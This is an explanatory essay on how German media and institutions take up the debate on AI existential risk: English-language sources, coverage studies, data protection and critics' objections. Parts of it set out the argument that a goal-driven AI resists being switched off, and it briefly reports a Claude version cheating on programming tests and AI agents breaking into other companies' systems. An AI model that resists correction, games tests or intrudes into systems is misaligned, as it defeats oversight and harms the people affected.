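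Von Wendt adapts English material more freely. When he spoke to Heil, he quoted Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, in German and in quotation marks, as saying that if we forget to mention a variable that matters to us, the AI may set it to an extreme value. Russell wrote in 2014 that when a system optimises a function of *n* variables and the objective depends on only some of them, it will often set the others to extreme values. Von Wendt removed the mathematics and changed "often" to *womöglich* ("possibly"), which makes his version more cautious than the original.

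The printed version of that interview lists five references, all in English. Heil and von Wendt cite Bostrom's book in the Oxford edition, although the German edition had been available for ten years. The people von Wendt cites in support of the warning, such as Bengio, Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, all publish in English. The only living German author named in the conversation is the columnist Sascha Lobo, who distrusts the warning.

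Five references can illustrate the influence of English-language material but are too few to measure it. A text in English also need not come from an English-speaking country. Only two of the five are by American organisations. Bengio works in Montreal, Bostrom is Swedish, and Frank Hutter, a co-author of the paper listed under Bengio's name, was a professor in Freiburg at the time. Much of what looks like an import from the English-speaking world is international research, written in English because researchers share that language.

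An interview with Russell in the German business daily Handelsblatt (2026) illustrates the risk of borrowing authority. Russell said the AI boom had a 75% chance of ending in a burst bubble and a 25% chance of producing systems more powerful than people, with no known way of controlling them. He added that the companies themselves put the chance of extinction at 10%, 20%, 25% or in some cases 50% if they reach this goal. The interviewer then asked whether the probability that AI wipes out humanity was as high as 50%, and Russell said yes, referring to Emmett Shear, who had briefly run OpenAI. German readers thus received an American executive's guess through a Berkeley professor, without the condition that the companies succeed. Multiplying Russell's 25% by the highest estimate gives 12.5%, though the true figure on his assumptions would be higher, since the breakthroughs could also come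 after a crash.

### When something happens in America

German media can react quickly to warnings about AI. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), Anthropic researchers publicly acknowledged on 8 September 2026 that AI might kill off humanity within a decade. The newsletter AInauten ran an item on such warnings the next day.

Later German texts differ in how much they added. *Was Sie über die KI-Weltuntergangsdebatte wissen sollten* (2026) appeared on 15 September in the Swiss business magazine Bilanz, in its section for articles from The Wall Street Journal. On the same day, the German magazine Krautreporter published Reinboth's *Die seltsamen Warnungen der KI-Bosse, verständlich erklärt*, which answers questions a worried reader might ask. Its first two links show why counting links by language is not enough. One leads to an English essay by Anthropic's head, Dario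 Amodei, and the other to a German page of the broadcaster ZDF about a resignation at Anthropic.

A day earlier, the Science Media Center had collected statements from nine researchers, most of them in Germany. In *Verlangsamte KI-Forschung nötig?*, Hagendorff, Hennig and colleagues (2026) respond to a call for slower development by Amodei, an American, but the views they give are their own, and German journalists could quote them without translation. The researchers favour regulation and evaluation, and regard the risks as real but difficult to measure.

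### The paper clip machine

Bostrom's paper clip example has been through most of these stages. In *Superintelligence*, an AI whose final goal is to make as many paper clips as possible manages a factory, and turns first the Earth and then ever larger parts of the universe into paper clips. Bostrom adds that a modest target would not help, because an AI told to make exactly one million could never be completely certain it had counted correctly and might use up the planet's resources checking.

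In 2024, Heil reduced the example to one sentence, in which an AI ordered to make paper clips could escape control so that nobody can stop it from reaching its goal. He left out the transformed universe and the miscounted million clips but kept the AI's reason for resisting people, which is arguably the more important half of the argument and the half von Wendt cares about most.

Von Wendt had already mentioned a German alternative, Goethe's *Zauberlehrling*, which many Germans read at school. Like the paper clip machine, the broom in the poem follows an order without limit. When the apprentice splits it with an axe, both halves get up and fetch water, so the attempt to switch it off doubles the problem. For a German audience this is a better example than Bostrom's in nearly every respect. Its weakness is that the old sorcerer comes home and puts everything right, while the argument about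 superintelligence assumes that there is nobody who could do this.

In September 2026, the paper clip example reached the headlines. Bilanz kept the gist of it in a summary, warning that AI could wipe out humanity even if the bots only want to make paper clips. A day later, the news site ntv put the words "Schicksal als Büroklammer" ("fate as a paper clip") above Stoppel's *Wie könnte eine Super-KI die Menschheit auslöschen?* (2026). That phrase has people becoming paper clips, as they do at the end of Bostrom's thought experiment, but omits the AI's goal of making paper clips. The Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger, a Cologne newspaper, moved furthest from the original with "Büroklammern könnten ausreichen" ("paper clips could be enough"), its headline for Schmitz's *Fünf Szenarien, wie KI die Menschheit auslöschen könnte*. Someone who reads only those three words might think the AI would use paper clips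 as a weapon.

English-language editors shorten the paperclip example as severely as German ones do, so translation isn't to blame. An absurd object attracts more attention than a paragraph about final goals. In June 2023, the news agency AFP used the English subheading "Paperclips of doom" in an article that appeared as Inquirer's *Will AI really destroy humanity?* (2023). In October 2026, Engelsberg Ideas' *Will AI really turn us into paperclips?* (2026) argued that such thought experiments reveal less about AI than about our own intuitions and fears. The German version lost only a joke that may remind English speakers of Clippy, the irritating paper clip in Microsoft's office software, which Germans knew as Karl Klammer.

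### Which words stay English

German has no standard word for "alignment". Von Wendt told Heil that *Zielangleichungs-Problem* was *holprig*, literally "bumpy". He did not explain why, but the word is long even by German standards, and *Angleichung* usually means evening out a difference, as when politicians raised East German pensions to the western level. It can therefore suggest that people and machines should both adjust their goals, when the aim is for the machine to adopt ours.

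*Ausrichtung* ("orientation") is the main alternative. The Austrian branch of the legal publisher LexisNexis uses it in *Superintelligenz*, a page on how people might supervise systems cleverer than themselves. The word suggests a compass needle and is easier to say, but it doesn't specify what the AI should be oriented towards. Linß avoids this problem by keeping "AI-Alignment" and explaining it with the verb *ausrichten*, as the question of how to direct AI in accordance with human interests. This is probably the best solution for a newspaper, but it produces an odd mixture, since Linß calls AI *KI* everywhere else. Droemer writes *KI-Alignment*, which is half translated, and LexisNexis uses the English abbreviation AI even in ordinary German sentences.

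German could adopt "superintelligence" directly as *Superintelligenz* because both parts of the word already existed in the language. Headline writers often prefer *Super-KI*, which is shorter but could also mean an especially good chatbot. *Kontrollverlust* ("loss of control") is fully established, perhaps because Germans already used it to describe people losing control when they drink too much. "Existential" has two correct German spellings. Strasser writes *existentielle Risiken* and others write *existenzielle*, so searching for only one spelling can miss German texts.

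The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book has been translated into German in different ways. acTVism adds "Wenn jemand sie baut, sterben alle" in brackets, where *sie* refers to the AI. The Stuttgarter Zeitung uses "Wenn es jemand baut, sterben alle", and its *es* is vaguer and closer to the menace of the English "it". Droemer avoided choosing between the two pronouns.

An English word can affect the tone of a German text. *Weltuntergang durch KI*, an article in the regional newspaper Schwarzwälder Bote, asks in its summary whether "Doomsday-Szenarien" distract from the real dangers, then says that some thinkers warn of a total *Kontrollverlust*. The English word, which sounds like something from a film, appears in the sceptical question, while the warning uses the sober German one. This may be a coincidence, but the German word is the better choice for a writer who wants people to take the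 danger seriously.

### What German speakers contribute themselves

German authors have also produced work of their own. Von Wendt published *Das System* seven years before Bostrom's book, and the Effective Altruism Foundation's 2015 discussion paper made its own political proposals in German. Von Wendt also writes in English, and in his case the dependence runs both ways, since Kokotajlo's objections to *Agentic Mess* reached him only because his team had written it in English.

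Researchers usually write directly in English. The Karlsruhe review of 81 academic papers is in English, although one of its authors had interviewed von Wendt in German two years earlier. Hardly anyone abroad would read the review if it were in German. German-speaking researchers therefore contribute to the English literature, and a German journalist who later cites them appears to be importing an argument from abroad.

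German books critical of the AI industry do get translated. *New Book "AI and the New Fascism"* (Mühlhoff, 2025) lists the editions of a short book that Reclam published in German on 16 July 2025. A French edition followed on 11 September 2026, Pluto Press announced an English one for November 2026, and a Turkish one is due in 2027. The book also won a political book prize from the Friedrich Ebert Foundation. One book cannot establish a pattern, but this one shows that a German text about AI can find foreign publishers when it offers something they don't already have.

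### What the dependence costs

Delay is the easiest cost to check, and it varies enormously.

| Work or event | In English | In German | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, *Superintelligence* | 2014 | 2014 | Same year |
| Bostrom's essay on preventing existential risks | 2013 | 2018 | 5 years |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | 16 September 2025 | Reviewed as new on 28 September 2026 | About a year |
| Fang's interview with Soares | 19 September 2025 | 14 October 2025 | 25 days |
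| Warnings by Anthropic researchers | 8 September 2026 | 9 September 2026 (AInauten) | 1 day |
| Mühlhoff's book | Announced for November 2026 | 16 July 2025 | 16 months, from German into English |

A year's delay can make examples outdated. The Fang interview, for instance, mentions a version of Claude that cheated in programming tests, which was news in September 2025 but looked minor after AI agents broke into other companies' systems the following summer. The delay matters much less for the basic argument, since the explanation of instrumental goals in a book from 2014 still applies.

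The foreign look is probably more damaging, because it gives people a reason to dismiss the argument without examining it. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's complaint about billionaires' money is easier to believe when the experts, the institutes and half the vocabulary come from California. None of this affects whether the argument is correct. Publishers also use the American origin as a selling point. The blurb of the German edition of *Life 3.0*, by the physicist Max Tegmark, promises exclusive insights into the laboratories of the world's leading AI developers and calls MIT the most important technological think tank in the United States.

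On the other hand, German speakers who relied only on local material would know far less. The leading AI companies are mostly American and their documents are in English, as are most reports of experiments on AI systems that resist shutdown or cheat. Reading the originals also protects people from mistakes such as the "if" that Handelsblatt left out. For anyone who reads English well, the dependence on English sources is mostly an advantage.

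Reliance on English material is a greater handicap for people who have to decide what Germany should do. Linß reports that Yudkowsky and Soares want concerted action by "the most important powers", and gives the United States, Britain, China and Russia as examples. A German reader convinced by their book may wonder what the German government could contribute, and will have to look for the answer in German-language material.

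## Do data protection and ethics dominate the German debate?

German newspapers treat AI mainly as a business story. Data protection and ethics have much more influence on German institutions than on headlines, which may be why many people believe these two subjects crowd out existential risk.

Heil and von Wendt disagreed over whether Germany neglects existential risk. Von Wendt said the subject was already high on the political agenda in the United States and Britain. Heil, who had pointed to German work on other AI risks, noted that opinions on uncontrollable AI differ widely. Elon Musk calls it an existential threat, while Yann LeCun considers it wild speculation based on doubtful studies.

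Neither of them offered figures. The claim that data protection and ethics dominate can mean that they get most of the media coverage of AI, or only that they get more coverage than extinction. The first reading is false for the years before ChatGPT, the period researchers have measured best. The second was probably true in those years, but by a surprisingly small margin.

### Newspapers before ChatGPT

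The longest study is by the Bertelsmann Stiftung (2021), a large private foundation. It covers more than 16,000 articles on AI and algorithms, published between 2005 and 2020 in leading German media and specialist blogs. *Blinde Flecken beim Gemeinwohl*, Hustedt and Overdiek's summary of the results, reports that coverage grew from an average of 17 articles a month in 2010 to 498 in 2020.

The researchers used topic modelling, in which software groups words that often occur together and people name each group. They sorted the resulting 18 topics into business (42.5%), society and politics (31.5%) and technology (26%). Even if every article on society and politics had been about data protection or ethics, business would still have been well ahead.

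*Everything, but hardly any science fiction* (Kieslich, Došenović and Marcinkowski, 2022) used the same method on 4,968 articles from 2018 to 2021. Its sample included regional newspapers and was limited to articles that mentioned AI in the title or opening paragraph. The seven business topics made up about 32% of the coverage, science 18%, politics 15%, and ethics and society 10%.

Among the individual topics, ethics accounted for 3.75%, only about one percentage point more than "Future AI" (2.73%), which consisted mainly of dystopias and utopias. AI in fiction got more space than either, with 4.2%. Data protection did not form a topic of its own. Journalists certainly mentioned it, but the relevant words were probably spread across articles on regulation, social media and new products. The "Future AI" figure does not measure coverage of extinction, because the topic includes utopias and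 may include dystopias without extinction, such as surveillance states.

*Künstliche Intelligenz im medialen Diskurs* (Grittmann, Brink and Kann, 2025) cites older studies with similar findings. In an Austrian analysis of articles from 1991 to 2018, business representatives also dominated. A study of German reports on driverless cars from 2014 to 2017 found that journalists wrote mostly about technology and business. Ethical questions stayed in the background, even though philosophers often ask whom such a car should run over if it can't avoid an accident.

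CAIS's monitoring project *MeMo:KI*, to which Kieslich and colleagues also contributed, covers later years. Since 2021, its coders have reviewed each month's AI articles in 34 German print and online media and assigned each article exactly one topic. Business has been the most common topic here too, especially the hope of greater efficiency, and opportunities have outnumbered risks. The coders look only at the title and opening, so they would probably classify an article that begins with a new chatbot and ends by discussing human extinction as being about a product.

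Social media are much harder to assess. Derya Gür-Şeker's 2021 study for the Otto Brenner Stiftung, the research foundation of the metalworkers' union IG Metall, included them but dealt only with AI and work, so it cannot show whether Germans who discuss AI online mostly talk about privacy, extinction or something else.

### The year after ChatGPT

In a study published by the same foundation, Grittmann and colleagues examined 2,217 articles from nine newspapers, magazines and news sites, published between December 2022 and November 2023. At least a third of each article was about AI. Coders recorded by hand what had prompted each one. Opinions and assessments of AI, especially of its risks and opportunities, prompted the most articles (26.9%), followed by the use of AI in everyday life and work (25.7%) and news from the AI industry (23.5%). Political demands and decisions prompted 10.1%.

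These categories don't answer the question, because a guest column on extinction and one on privacy would both count as opinions. The study gives no separate share for either subject, but it found that 27.1% of articles touched on social justice. That includes job losses, discrimination and companies' power over data, as well as the electricity consumption of data centres. Many of these articles covered the subject in a sentence or two.

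In the last days of March 2023, the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in AI development, and at almost the same time Italy's data protection authority temporarily banned ChatGPT. Media across Germany covered both events. Grittmann and colleagues noticed a particular concentration of articles about the call for a pause. Judging by this rough comparison, a story about loss of control could compete with one about data protection, at least for a while.

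After the call for a pause, the words *Kontrollverlust* ("loss of control") and *Auslöschung* ("extinction") appeared in newspapers of very different political leanings, along with references to *Terminator* and Goethe's *Zauberlehrling* ("The Sorcerer's Apprentice"). Journalists often distanced themselves from such images; the Süddeutsche Zeitung, for instance, dismissed both digital apocalypses and fantasies of saving the world as advertising for the industry.

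Von Wendt thinks Germany neglects existential risk, while Grittmann and colleagues fear that stories about future machines distract from present inequality between people. Both could be right, since most of the coverage was about neither. But Grittmann and colleagues' evidence on such stories comes from about 600 articles they had chosen for mentioning social justice. It shows that future machines and social justice appeared in the same articles, but not how common either subject was. Brink and Grittmann's *Diversität in der Berichterstattung über die sozialen Folgen Künstlicher Intelligenz* analyses the same articles, so it is not independent confirmation.

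### Who gets quoted, in Germany and elsewhere

Grittmann and colleagues also used software to count how often the articles named particular people and organisations. Business accounted for 67% of the 24,263 mentions, politics for 18%, science for 13%, and civil society, including trade unions, for 2%. OpenAI and its head, Sam Altman, alone made up almost a fifth. No non-governmental organisation, and therefore no digital-rights group, appeared in the count for the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung (FAZ), Focus or tagesschau.de.

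*Who dominates the discourse on text-generative artificial intelligence?* (Lüders, Promies and colleagues, 2026) found a less lopsided result. In ten newspapers from November 2022 to April 2024, scientists spoke almost as often as entrepreneurs. The results probably differ mainly because Lüders and colleagues counted people who actually spoke in an article, whereas a mention of Microsoft was enough for the other count. Still, most of the expertise in their sample came from developing AI, often in companies, and independent assessments of how the technology works were scarce. The study covers speakers and doesn't report what share of the coverage each theme received.

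| Study | Material | Period | Method | Main result | Extinction or loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bertelsmann Stiftung | More than 16,000 articles | 2005–2020 | Topic modelling | Business 42.5%, society and politics 31.5%, technology 26% | No separate figure found |
| Kieslich and colleagues | 4,968 articles | 2018–2021 | Topic modelling | Business about 32%, ethics and society about 10% | Only within "Future AI" (2.73%) |
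| CAIS | 34 outlets | Monthly since 2021 | One topic per article, coded by hand | Business leads, no overall shares found | No figure found |
| Grittmann and colleagues | 2,217 articles, nine outlets | December 2022 – November 2023 | Occasions coded by hand, language analysed in a selection | Opinions 26.9%, use 25.7%, industry 23.5% | Described, not counted |
| Lüders and colleagues | Ten newspapers | November 2022 – April 2024 | Semi-automated count of speakers | Scientists almost level with entrepreneurs | Not part of the study |

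Coverage in Britain and the United States seems to have been similar, at least before ChatGPT. Lüders and colleagues cite a British study from 2018 in which entrepreneurs also came first and scientists second. In an American study of 399 newspaper articles from before ChatGPT, 64.7% of the articles quoted people from companies, 29.1% researchers and 23.6% other experts, such as ethicists. Nobody appears to have coded German, British and American articles with the same categories, so it is impossible to say whether extinction got more space in one country than another.

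But von Wendt was talking about politics, and there he had a point. In November 2023 the British government hosted an international summit on AI safety and founded an institute to test advanced models for dangerous capabilities. Germany had no such institute at the time. German reports on the summit did not always stress the danger, either. Grittmann and colleagues quote a tagesschau.de report that said participants wanted to give AI enough room to develop and warned against too much regulation.

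### Why privacy and ethics have institutions

In 1970 the German state of Hesse passed the world's first data protection law. A federal law followed in 1977. In 1983, when many people objected to a planned census, the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that everyone has a right to decide how others use their personal data. The court called this *informationelle Selbstbestimmung* ("informational self-determination") and derived it from human dignity and the free development of the personality. Since 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has also applied.

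Germany's federal data protection commissioner and state authorities can investigate a company, order it to stop using certain data, and in many cases fine it. After Italy banned ChatGPT, German authorities sent OpenAI questions about how the chatbot handled personal data. They could do this under existing law because ChatGPT was already processing information about people in Germany. Someone who fears that a future model will escape control can't make a comparable complaint, because no one has been harmed yet and perhaps no authority is responsible.

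AI also creates new problems for data protection specialists. A system can use apparently harmless information to predict a person's health risks or sexual identity. Grittmann and colleagues cite a proposal by Rainer Mühlhoff to protect such inferences as well as the data people have handed over. This is a natural extension of existing law, and privacy lawyers can work on it without changing fields.

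Digital-rights groups reinforce this focus. The Chaos Computer Club, an association of hackers founded in 1981, has exposed careless handling of data for decades. AlgorithmWatch concentrates on how automated decisions affect people's rights, and considers talk of existential risk a successful strategy of the AI industry. These groups rarely appear in general AI coverage, but journalists turn to them for articles on discrimination or surveillance. They can also point to actual cases, such as software unfairly rejecting an applicant.

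The German Ethics Council, which advises the government and parliament, published its opinion *Mensch und Maschine* ("Human and Machine") on 20 March 2023, days before the call for a pause. The Bundestag had requested it long before ChatGPT was released. The Council examined medicine, schools, public communication and public administration, and asked in each case whether handing tasks to machines expands or reduces people's room to act. It argued that software has no intentions and can't bear responsibility, so AI must not replace human beings.

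The Ethics Council asked what people should delegate, while von Wendt asks whether they could still take it back. The Council's view that machines have no real intentions doesn't refute his argument, which requires only that a system pursues a goal. The Council's opinion had some influence on the debate about inequality. In the articles on social justice, Grittmann and colleagues counted 128 mentions of the Council, compared with 164 of the labour ministry. But the Council's mentions were only about 1.6% of all those they counted in these articles.

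The EU's AI Act follows much the same logic as these institutions. It bans certain practices, such as some forms of social scoring, and sets strict requirements for uses that can seriously affect people's rights, for example in recruitment, education and policing. German organisations could therefore draw on their knowledge of privacy and discrimination in the negotiations. The Act also has rules for the most capable general models, and its recitals mention problems of control and models that copy themselves, so it leaves room for concerns about both fundamental rights and loss of control.

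### Germany's position on foundation models

The German government's most important intervention in the negotiations on the EU AI Act concerned foundation models and had little to do with data protection or ethics. Foundation models are general AI models, such as GPT-4, on which companies can build many different products. The European Parliament wanted binding obligations for the developers of such models. Germany, France and Italy opposed this in a joint paper in November 2023, proposing that the law regulate applications and that model developers commit to codes of conduct, initially without penalties.

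The three governments worried about Europe's competitiveness. Germany had high hopes for Aleph Alpha, a company in Heidelberg, and France for Mistral in Paris. Aleph Alpha presented itself as a trustworthy alternative to its American rivals, according to a report in Die Welt that Grittmann and colleagues cite. German industry could therefore use ethics as a selling point while the government tried to spare it binding rules. In February 2023 Bavaria's digital minister, Judith Gerlach, had already asked politicians to promote AI and not overregulate it.

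Regulating only applications doesn't address the main concern of people worried about loss of control. A hiring program becomes risky when a company uses it to sort applicants, but a model capable of resisting its developers could be dangerous before they sell it. People worried about discrimination also had reason to object, since a bias in one model can end up in hundreds of products. The two groups supposedly compete for attention, but they shared an interest in opposing the government's position.

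The compromise of December 2023 did not meet Germany's demand. It requires developers of general models with systemic risks to test them, assess and reduce those risks, and report serious incidents. Von Wendt told Heil he was glad the German demand had apparently failed. But he doubted the new rules would achieve much, because nobody understands why a system like GPT-4 makes one decision and not another.

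### Exceptions to the rule

Germany's Federal Ministry of Education and Research funded the Karlsruhe project on uncontrollable AI, led by Heil, in 2024 and 2025. The researchers wanted to find out whether AI could escape control and threaten humanity. ITAS describes the project as one half of a larger one on systemic and existential risks.

They planned to review the literature and then run a Delphi survey, in which experts usually answer the same questions in several rounds and see a summary of the others' answers between rounds. Interviews would then relate the results to Germany. The review appeared in 2026 as Bareis and colleagues' *AI going rogue?*, which is critical of the case for existential risk. The project's list of publications contains no results from the Delphi survey, which could have shown whether German experts neglect the risk or have considered it and disagree with von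 Wendt.

ITAS gives two reasons for the research. The first is that there are established ways to assess the consequences of AI for individuals and companies, but no consistent approach to systemic or existential risks. The second is that studying such risks early is supposed to help society accept AI and thereby contribute to its economic success. The researchers may have included this economic argument because they expected it to appeal to a ministry.

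Another exception comes from the civil-rights movement, where one would expect privacy to come first. Hügel's *Mein Leben wird ganz wunderbar*, an article in a journal of the civil-rights organisation Humanistische Union, introduces readers to the risks of AI. Its summary begins with scientists' warnings that self-improving AI could displace humanity. Hügel quotes Stephen Hawking, who thought machine intelligence might one day surpass ours by more than ours surpasses that of snails. Hügel concedes that one could dismiss this as alarmist but thinks ignoring the possibility would be unwise.

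Hügel then turns to more familiar subjects, including facial recognition, political manipulation and EU plans to scan private messages. He connects the two parts with a principle from the philosopher Hans Jonas, who wrote in 1979 that people should act in a way compatible with the permanence of genuine human life on Earth. Jonas was not thinking of AI, but his principle shows that ethics can include concern about extinction. Human survival was a major theme of German-language ethics long before the current debate about AI.

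Other authors mention human extinction mainly to introduce other topics. Budrich and Esser (2023) open *ChatGPT auf dem Weg zur Weltherrschaft?* with the fear that AI could take control and wipe out humanity, then discuss cheating at school, copyright, prejudice and disinformation. They conclude that the danger comes from people who misuse a powerful tool. They limit this conclusion to their chosen examples, rightly, since all of these are about what people do with AI. Someone searching for German texts on existential risk will find this article but learn little from it about why a machine might resist being switched off.

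### Which years and which outlets

How much data protection and ethics seem to dominate the debate depends on which newspaper someone reads. In the first year after ChatGPT's release, 44.5% of AI articles in the left-wing taz addressed social consequences, and only 8.8% covered industry news. Industry news made up 44% of AI articles at tagesschau.de and 30.6% at the conservative-liberal FAZ. A regular taz reader could reasonably believe that ethics dominates the German debate. But the FAZ published 585 articles on AI and the taz 137, so the FAZ's coverage counts for more in the overall figures.

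The claim fits specialised institutions better than any of these newspapers. Data protection authorities, the Ethics Council and digital-rights groups have good reasons to focus on harm to identifiable people, and they continue this work after press coverage fades. The claim fits government policy less well, as the dispute over foundation models showed.

Evidence on themes since 2024 is thin. CAIS's monthly monitoring fills part of the gap, but no published shares for extinction, loss of control or data protection could be found that cover the whole period. Nearly all the detailed figures date from before AI agents began breaking into other companies' systems, when the main fear was that pupils would use ChatGPT to do their homework. A claim in late 2026 that Germans discuss only privacy and ethics therefore rests on personal impression or on these older figures.

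## What do German-speaking critics object to, and what are the replies?

German-speaking critics often object that warnings about AI existential risk distract from present harm, rest on vague concepts or serve the people who pay for them. They rarely argue that people could never lose control of an AI. Each of these objections could be right even if the danger is real. To show that the danger is small, a critic has to refute one of the four steps of the basic argument, which lead from an AI with a goal to an AI that resists correction.

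### Whom the warnings serve

The columnist Sascha Lobo's warning that talk of speculative risks suits the AI companies combines three claims. The first is that attention is scarce, so debating superintelligence takes a parliament's time away from discrimination or disinformation. The second is that the companies that cause those harms benefit from this. The third is that anyone who warns of speculative risks helps the companies, even with the best intentions. In Heil and von Wendt's interview, von Wendt recalled that Lobo had called such people *nützliche Idioten* ("useful idiots").

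Von Wendt distrusts Elon Musk and Sam Altman too, since they may be speaking out of commercial calculation or self-importance and are doing everything they can to create the risks they warn about. But many scientists have also warned of the risk. In May 2023 more than 200 well-known scientists, including Bengio, Hinton and Russell, signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who was not an AI expert but had studied why people misjudge unfamiliar dangers, signed a similar appeal that autumn. Von Wendt finds it arrogant to call such people useful idiots.

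This would be a good answer to an accusation of bad faith, but Lobo's phrase isn't one. A useful idiot is sincere by definition, and a sincere scientist can still help a company. Von Wendt's other reply, that people should debate arguments and leave motives aside, is better. Even if Altman had warned of extinction purely to raise money, an AI with a goal would have the same reasons to avoid being switched off. Motives matter mainly to people who can't check the argument themselves and have to rely on the speaker's authority. Most people are in that position, so it is useful for them to know that many of the signatories have no AI product to sell.

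The accusation is still popular. In a taz column, *Ja, KI wird uns alle töten. Aber anders, als du denkst*, Sander (2026) treated the warnings of that autumn as a diversion by Anthropic. The most detailed German version comes from Nicolas Kayser-Bril, head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) begins with a meeting of the heads of several American cigarette companies at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953. They decided to ask for more research instead of attacking the evidence against smoking directly. Other industries copied them. According to Kayser-Bril, experts for Meta and YouTube were still using this tactic in March 2026, in a trial about addictive design.

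Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies now exaggerate a future danger from their product instead of playing down its dangers, so that present harms look small and only the makers of AI seem able to control it. The lists of AI risks that the American government published in 2016 and the European Commission published in 2021 didn't mention the collapse of society. The two open letters followed in spring 2023. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the Commission, repeated the warning of extinction in a speech and seconds later praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had drawn up in the United States. Kayser-Bril adds that she later pushed to weaken much of the AI Act.

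Kayser-Bril documents what people said and when, but he has to guess at their motives, and he marks these guesses with "perhaps" and "more likely". Some details also fit his theory badly. He attributes the May 2023 letter to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. They signed it, but the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published it and collected the signatures. The March letter, which called for a moratorium, came from the Future of Life Institute. Kayser-Bril is right that none of the executives who signed the March letter went on to pause their own work. That is a good reason to distrust those executives, but not the many signatories who had nothing to pause.

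Kayser-Bril notes that even the nuclear industry, which knows about catastrophes, always minimised the risk from its reactors, but this comparison can also support the opposite conclusion. Companies normally play down risks because frightened customers and governments are bad for business. An industry that says its product might kill everyone may be boasting about the product's power, but it also invites governments to intervene. That is roughly what happened in Brussels, so if the companies had hoped to escape regulation by talking about extinction, their first attempt failed. Three months after von der Leyen's speech, the EU agreed on binding duties for the developers of the most capable models, while keeping its rules against present harms.

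### Do people care less about present harm?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested Lobo's first claim, that one worry displaces another, in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants. Both work at the University of Zurich, but they recruited their participants in the United States and Britain.

One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read about immediate dangers, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, to keep the quality of the writing the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

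The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings. "n.s." marks changes that were not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested.

| Rating | Scale | February 2024 (3,000 people) | May 2024 (3,000 people) | June 2024 (4,800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
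| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 (n.s.) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 (n.s.) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 (n.s.) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 (n.s.) | +0.07 (n.s.) |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 (n.s.) | +0.11 (n.s.) |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about extinction. Nearly all the figures for immediate harm are also positive, whereas they should be negative if the headlines had distracted people from it. The exception is a drop of 0.42 points in May, which narrowly missed statistical significance. This is the study's strongest evidence of distraction, but the drop did not reappear in a larger sample a month later. In every group, people considered AI more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and thought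 immediate harm more likely.

The study's weakness, as far as Lobo's argument is concerned, is that respondents can rate both dangers highly, whereas a ministry with one free post has to choose. Reading five headlines is also very different from living through several weeks of warnings, as Germans did in September 2026. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research on what happens when people see AI as humanlike, similarly counts the Zurich result as evidence against distraction in individuals but treats the effect on political agendas, funding and regulators' attention as an open question.

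There is less evidence about institutions. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into separate claims, including that talk of extinction makes politicians concentrate on future AI and that this focus would keep them from dealing with current harm. It concludes that the claims are largely unsupported, because attention to immediate problems has not fallen and has sometimes grown. This is reassuring but not conclusive, since attention to discrimination might have grown even faster if nobody had mentioned extinction.

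Others reject the choice. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay by the philosopher Huw Price, an emeritus professor at the University of Bonn, responds to a *Nature* editorial that called for people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. Price asks why we shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. There is no good reason not to care about both, but budgets still require a choice because money spent on one project is not available for another.

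The name of the field can influence whose views are heard. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) compares a broad definition, which covers any harm from AI, with a narrow one limited to catastrophes caused by future systems. Under the narrow definition, politicians who want advice on AI safety would have no reason to invite an expert on biased hiring software. Companies could also talk about safety while resisting effective rules. People who worry about extinction could avoid both problems by saying "loss of control" instead of "AI safety" when that is the risk they mean. This would take little effort and give Lobo and Kayser-Bril less to object to.

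### AlgorithmWatch's case against longtermism

AlgorithmWatch published a more philosophical criticism seven months before Kayser-Bril's article. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) take long-term risks seriously and agree that future people matter. They object to centring the debate on AGI and superintelligence, and to the combination of longtermism and effective altruism that they think led to this focus. They see three weaknesses.

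The first objection is to technological determinism. Sam Altman and others talk about AGI as if it were bound to arrive, so people discuss how to align it with human values and forget to ask whether they want it, who should build it and under what rules. This is a fair criticism of Altman, but a strange one to make of people who want to stop superintelligence. Loi and colleagues' example of a pessimistic determinist is Eliezer Yudkowsky, and the article they cite is titled "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down". His call for a shutdown only makes sense if development can be stopped. PauseAI and von Wendt also treat building superintelligence as a choice, as AlgorithmWatch asks.

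The second weakness is false precision. Longtermists multiply the probability of an outcome by the number of people it affects. If that number includes all future generations, even a 1% chance of extinction outweighs any harm to people alive today, and human rights no longer affect the result. Loi and colleagues also point out that the 1% comes from experts' opinions about something that has never happened, so it can't be checked by repeated trials, as the probability of a coin landing on heads can.

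They are right about the coin. But the conclusion doesn't depend on future generations. A 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people now alive means an average of 80 million deaths, and a chance of one in ten thousand means 800,000. Somebody who never thinks beyond their grandchildren would still want to prevent that. Uncertainty about the probability doesn't favour either side. A government that ignores the danger because nobody can calculate it is also estimating that the danger is small enough to ignore.

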